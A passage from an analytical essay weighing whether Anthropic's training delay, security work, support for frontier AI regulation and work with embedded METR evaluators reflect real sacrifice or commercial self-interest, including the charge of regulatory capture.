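| Six companies sign the accord | Tied hands, with no set penalty; installments for any company that pays for real audits | Weak until the audits exist |
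| Anthropic delays its training run and moves staff | Installments, in revenue lost later; partly reducible, because the new security is useful for keeping the promise | Moderate, because outsiders can't see how much it lost |

Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, according to UA.News, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It could have avoided the expense of much of this work if it meant to ignore its new standard for the next model. But a company also has a selfish reason to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product, so the security work is weaker evidence of concern for other people than the alignment work is.

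### Two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This small effect doesn't imply that Anthropic gave up little by waiting.

Suppose two companies are racing towards a dangerous level of ability. Company A would reach it on day 300 and company B on day 303. If A waits 42 days, it gets there on day 342, but B still arrives on day 303, so the world gains three days. A goes from three days ahead to 39 days behind, and may lose customers and staff as a result. If B had been a year behind, the same wait would have gained the world 42 days, and A would have kept its lead.

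The closer the race, the less one company's delay helps everyone else and the more it can hurt that company. But a delay can also have little effect because the company makes up the lost time, and then it sacrifices little too. Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover part of the time, though far from all of it. Outsiders can't tell from the forecast alone how much of the difference between six weeks and three days comes from rivals who kept going and how much comes from Anthropic catching up.

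If Anthropic's leaders agreed with the forecasters, they made a sacrifice that they expected would hardly slow AI down, and they might have done so for the sake of the company's reputation. But the stated purpose was to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned, and the number of days by which the measures delay danger doesn't measure either. Amodei also presented the measures as a demonstration of the law he wants. Setting an example can be worthwhile even if it achieves little by itself, although a company that wanted only praise would describe its conduct in the same way.

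In October Amodei wrote that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted by Tech Trenches). If he is right, the company sacrificed more before the July incidents than after them, when the public was paying more attention and the reward for caution was higher. This is his own estimate, made while defending the company from a critic, but it suggests that outsiders can learn more from what a company gave up before a crisis than from what it gave up afterwards.

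### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have another explanation for why an AI company would ask for rules. They suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, for example by supporting requirements that its smaller competitors can't afford. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

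Tech Trenches makes the economic case that regulation can benefit an established company by keeping out rivals. Amodei's proposed law would require government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to build the next. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion from its share sale and could easily pay for these, while a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have to meet the same requirements with far less money. If the rules cost an established company 5 a year but keep out a rival that would have taken 8 a year in profit, the company is 3 a year better off with the rules, so supporting them is no sacrifice, even though its complaints about the paperwork are sincere.

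Amodei replies partly by citing his record, writing in the September essay that Anthropic had long argued for regulation despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and had tried to put prudence ahead of profit. The design of his proposal is a better answer. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small firms but not a well-funded challenger. Mowshowitz records that Amodei also opposes any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits just because it had complied with the law. A company using regulation to protect itself would normally want such a rule, and large companies with money to pay damages have the most to gain from it.

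The proposal's testing requirement would be a small burden for the leading companies because, as Mowshowitz points out, they already test their models before release. The waiting period would hurt them more, because a company that leads by a few months has the most to lose from a delay of two or three months. Anthropic's support for the waiting period is therefore better evidence of its priorities than its support for testing, especially if it still supports a long wait when a bill is close to passing.

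Albergotti, a technology journalist, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but the charge of capture doesn't require them to be insincere. Liron Shapira, a commentator quoted in the same article, accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried and still thought the company benefited from framing safety as a problem it could solve. People can believe in a rule that also benefits them, so outsiders who want to know a company's priorities need a case where its safety concerns and commercial interests conflict, such as a strict rule that would help Anthropic's smaller rivals.

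### What has happened since the accord

The accord's third layer, outside evaluation, has made the most visible progress so far. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had made the same commitment, and he called both promises excellent. He added that neither company was giving evaluators the full access employees have, because each has trade secrets to protect and letting outsiders in is expensive and awkward.

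Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated, very roughly, that progress on well-specified tests was twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic replied that the report was "missing too much", and readers had no way to settle the disagreement. The company has also said it will give six METR staff employee-like access to its offices and researchers.

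The visit was not a result of the accord, since it began on August 12, seven weeks before the signing and a month before Amodei's first essay. The six embedded staff fulfil a promise Anthropic made in that essay, which also came before the accord. A change at a company such as Meta or xAI, which had shown less interest in outside evaluators, would be better evidence that the accord had an effect. Even there, a new auditor might be a response to California's law or to the summer's incidents.

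Each company also still decides whether to give evaluators access. Mother Jones contrasts this with bank examiners, who must meet strict independence standards, and notes that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. An evaluator that could lose access has a reason to word its findings carefully. If a company published the terms of access in advance, including what evaluators may see and who decides on redactions, outsiders could at least tell a limited inspection from a thorough one.

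The other three layers are harder to track because they concern teams and committees inside the companies. Each signatory could show progress without revealing trade secrets by naming its auditor and board committee and saying when the committee received its first report.

Anthropic's commitment will be tested earlier, in January, because Amodei said the company would extend its delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by then. It hasn't published the standard it will apply, so if training starts on schedule, outsiders won't know whether the company finished its security work or just waited out the delay. A second delay would be harder to explain as publicity than the first if it came after press coverage had died down and when rivals were about to release new models.
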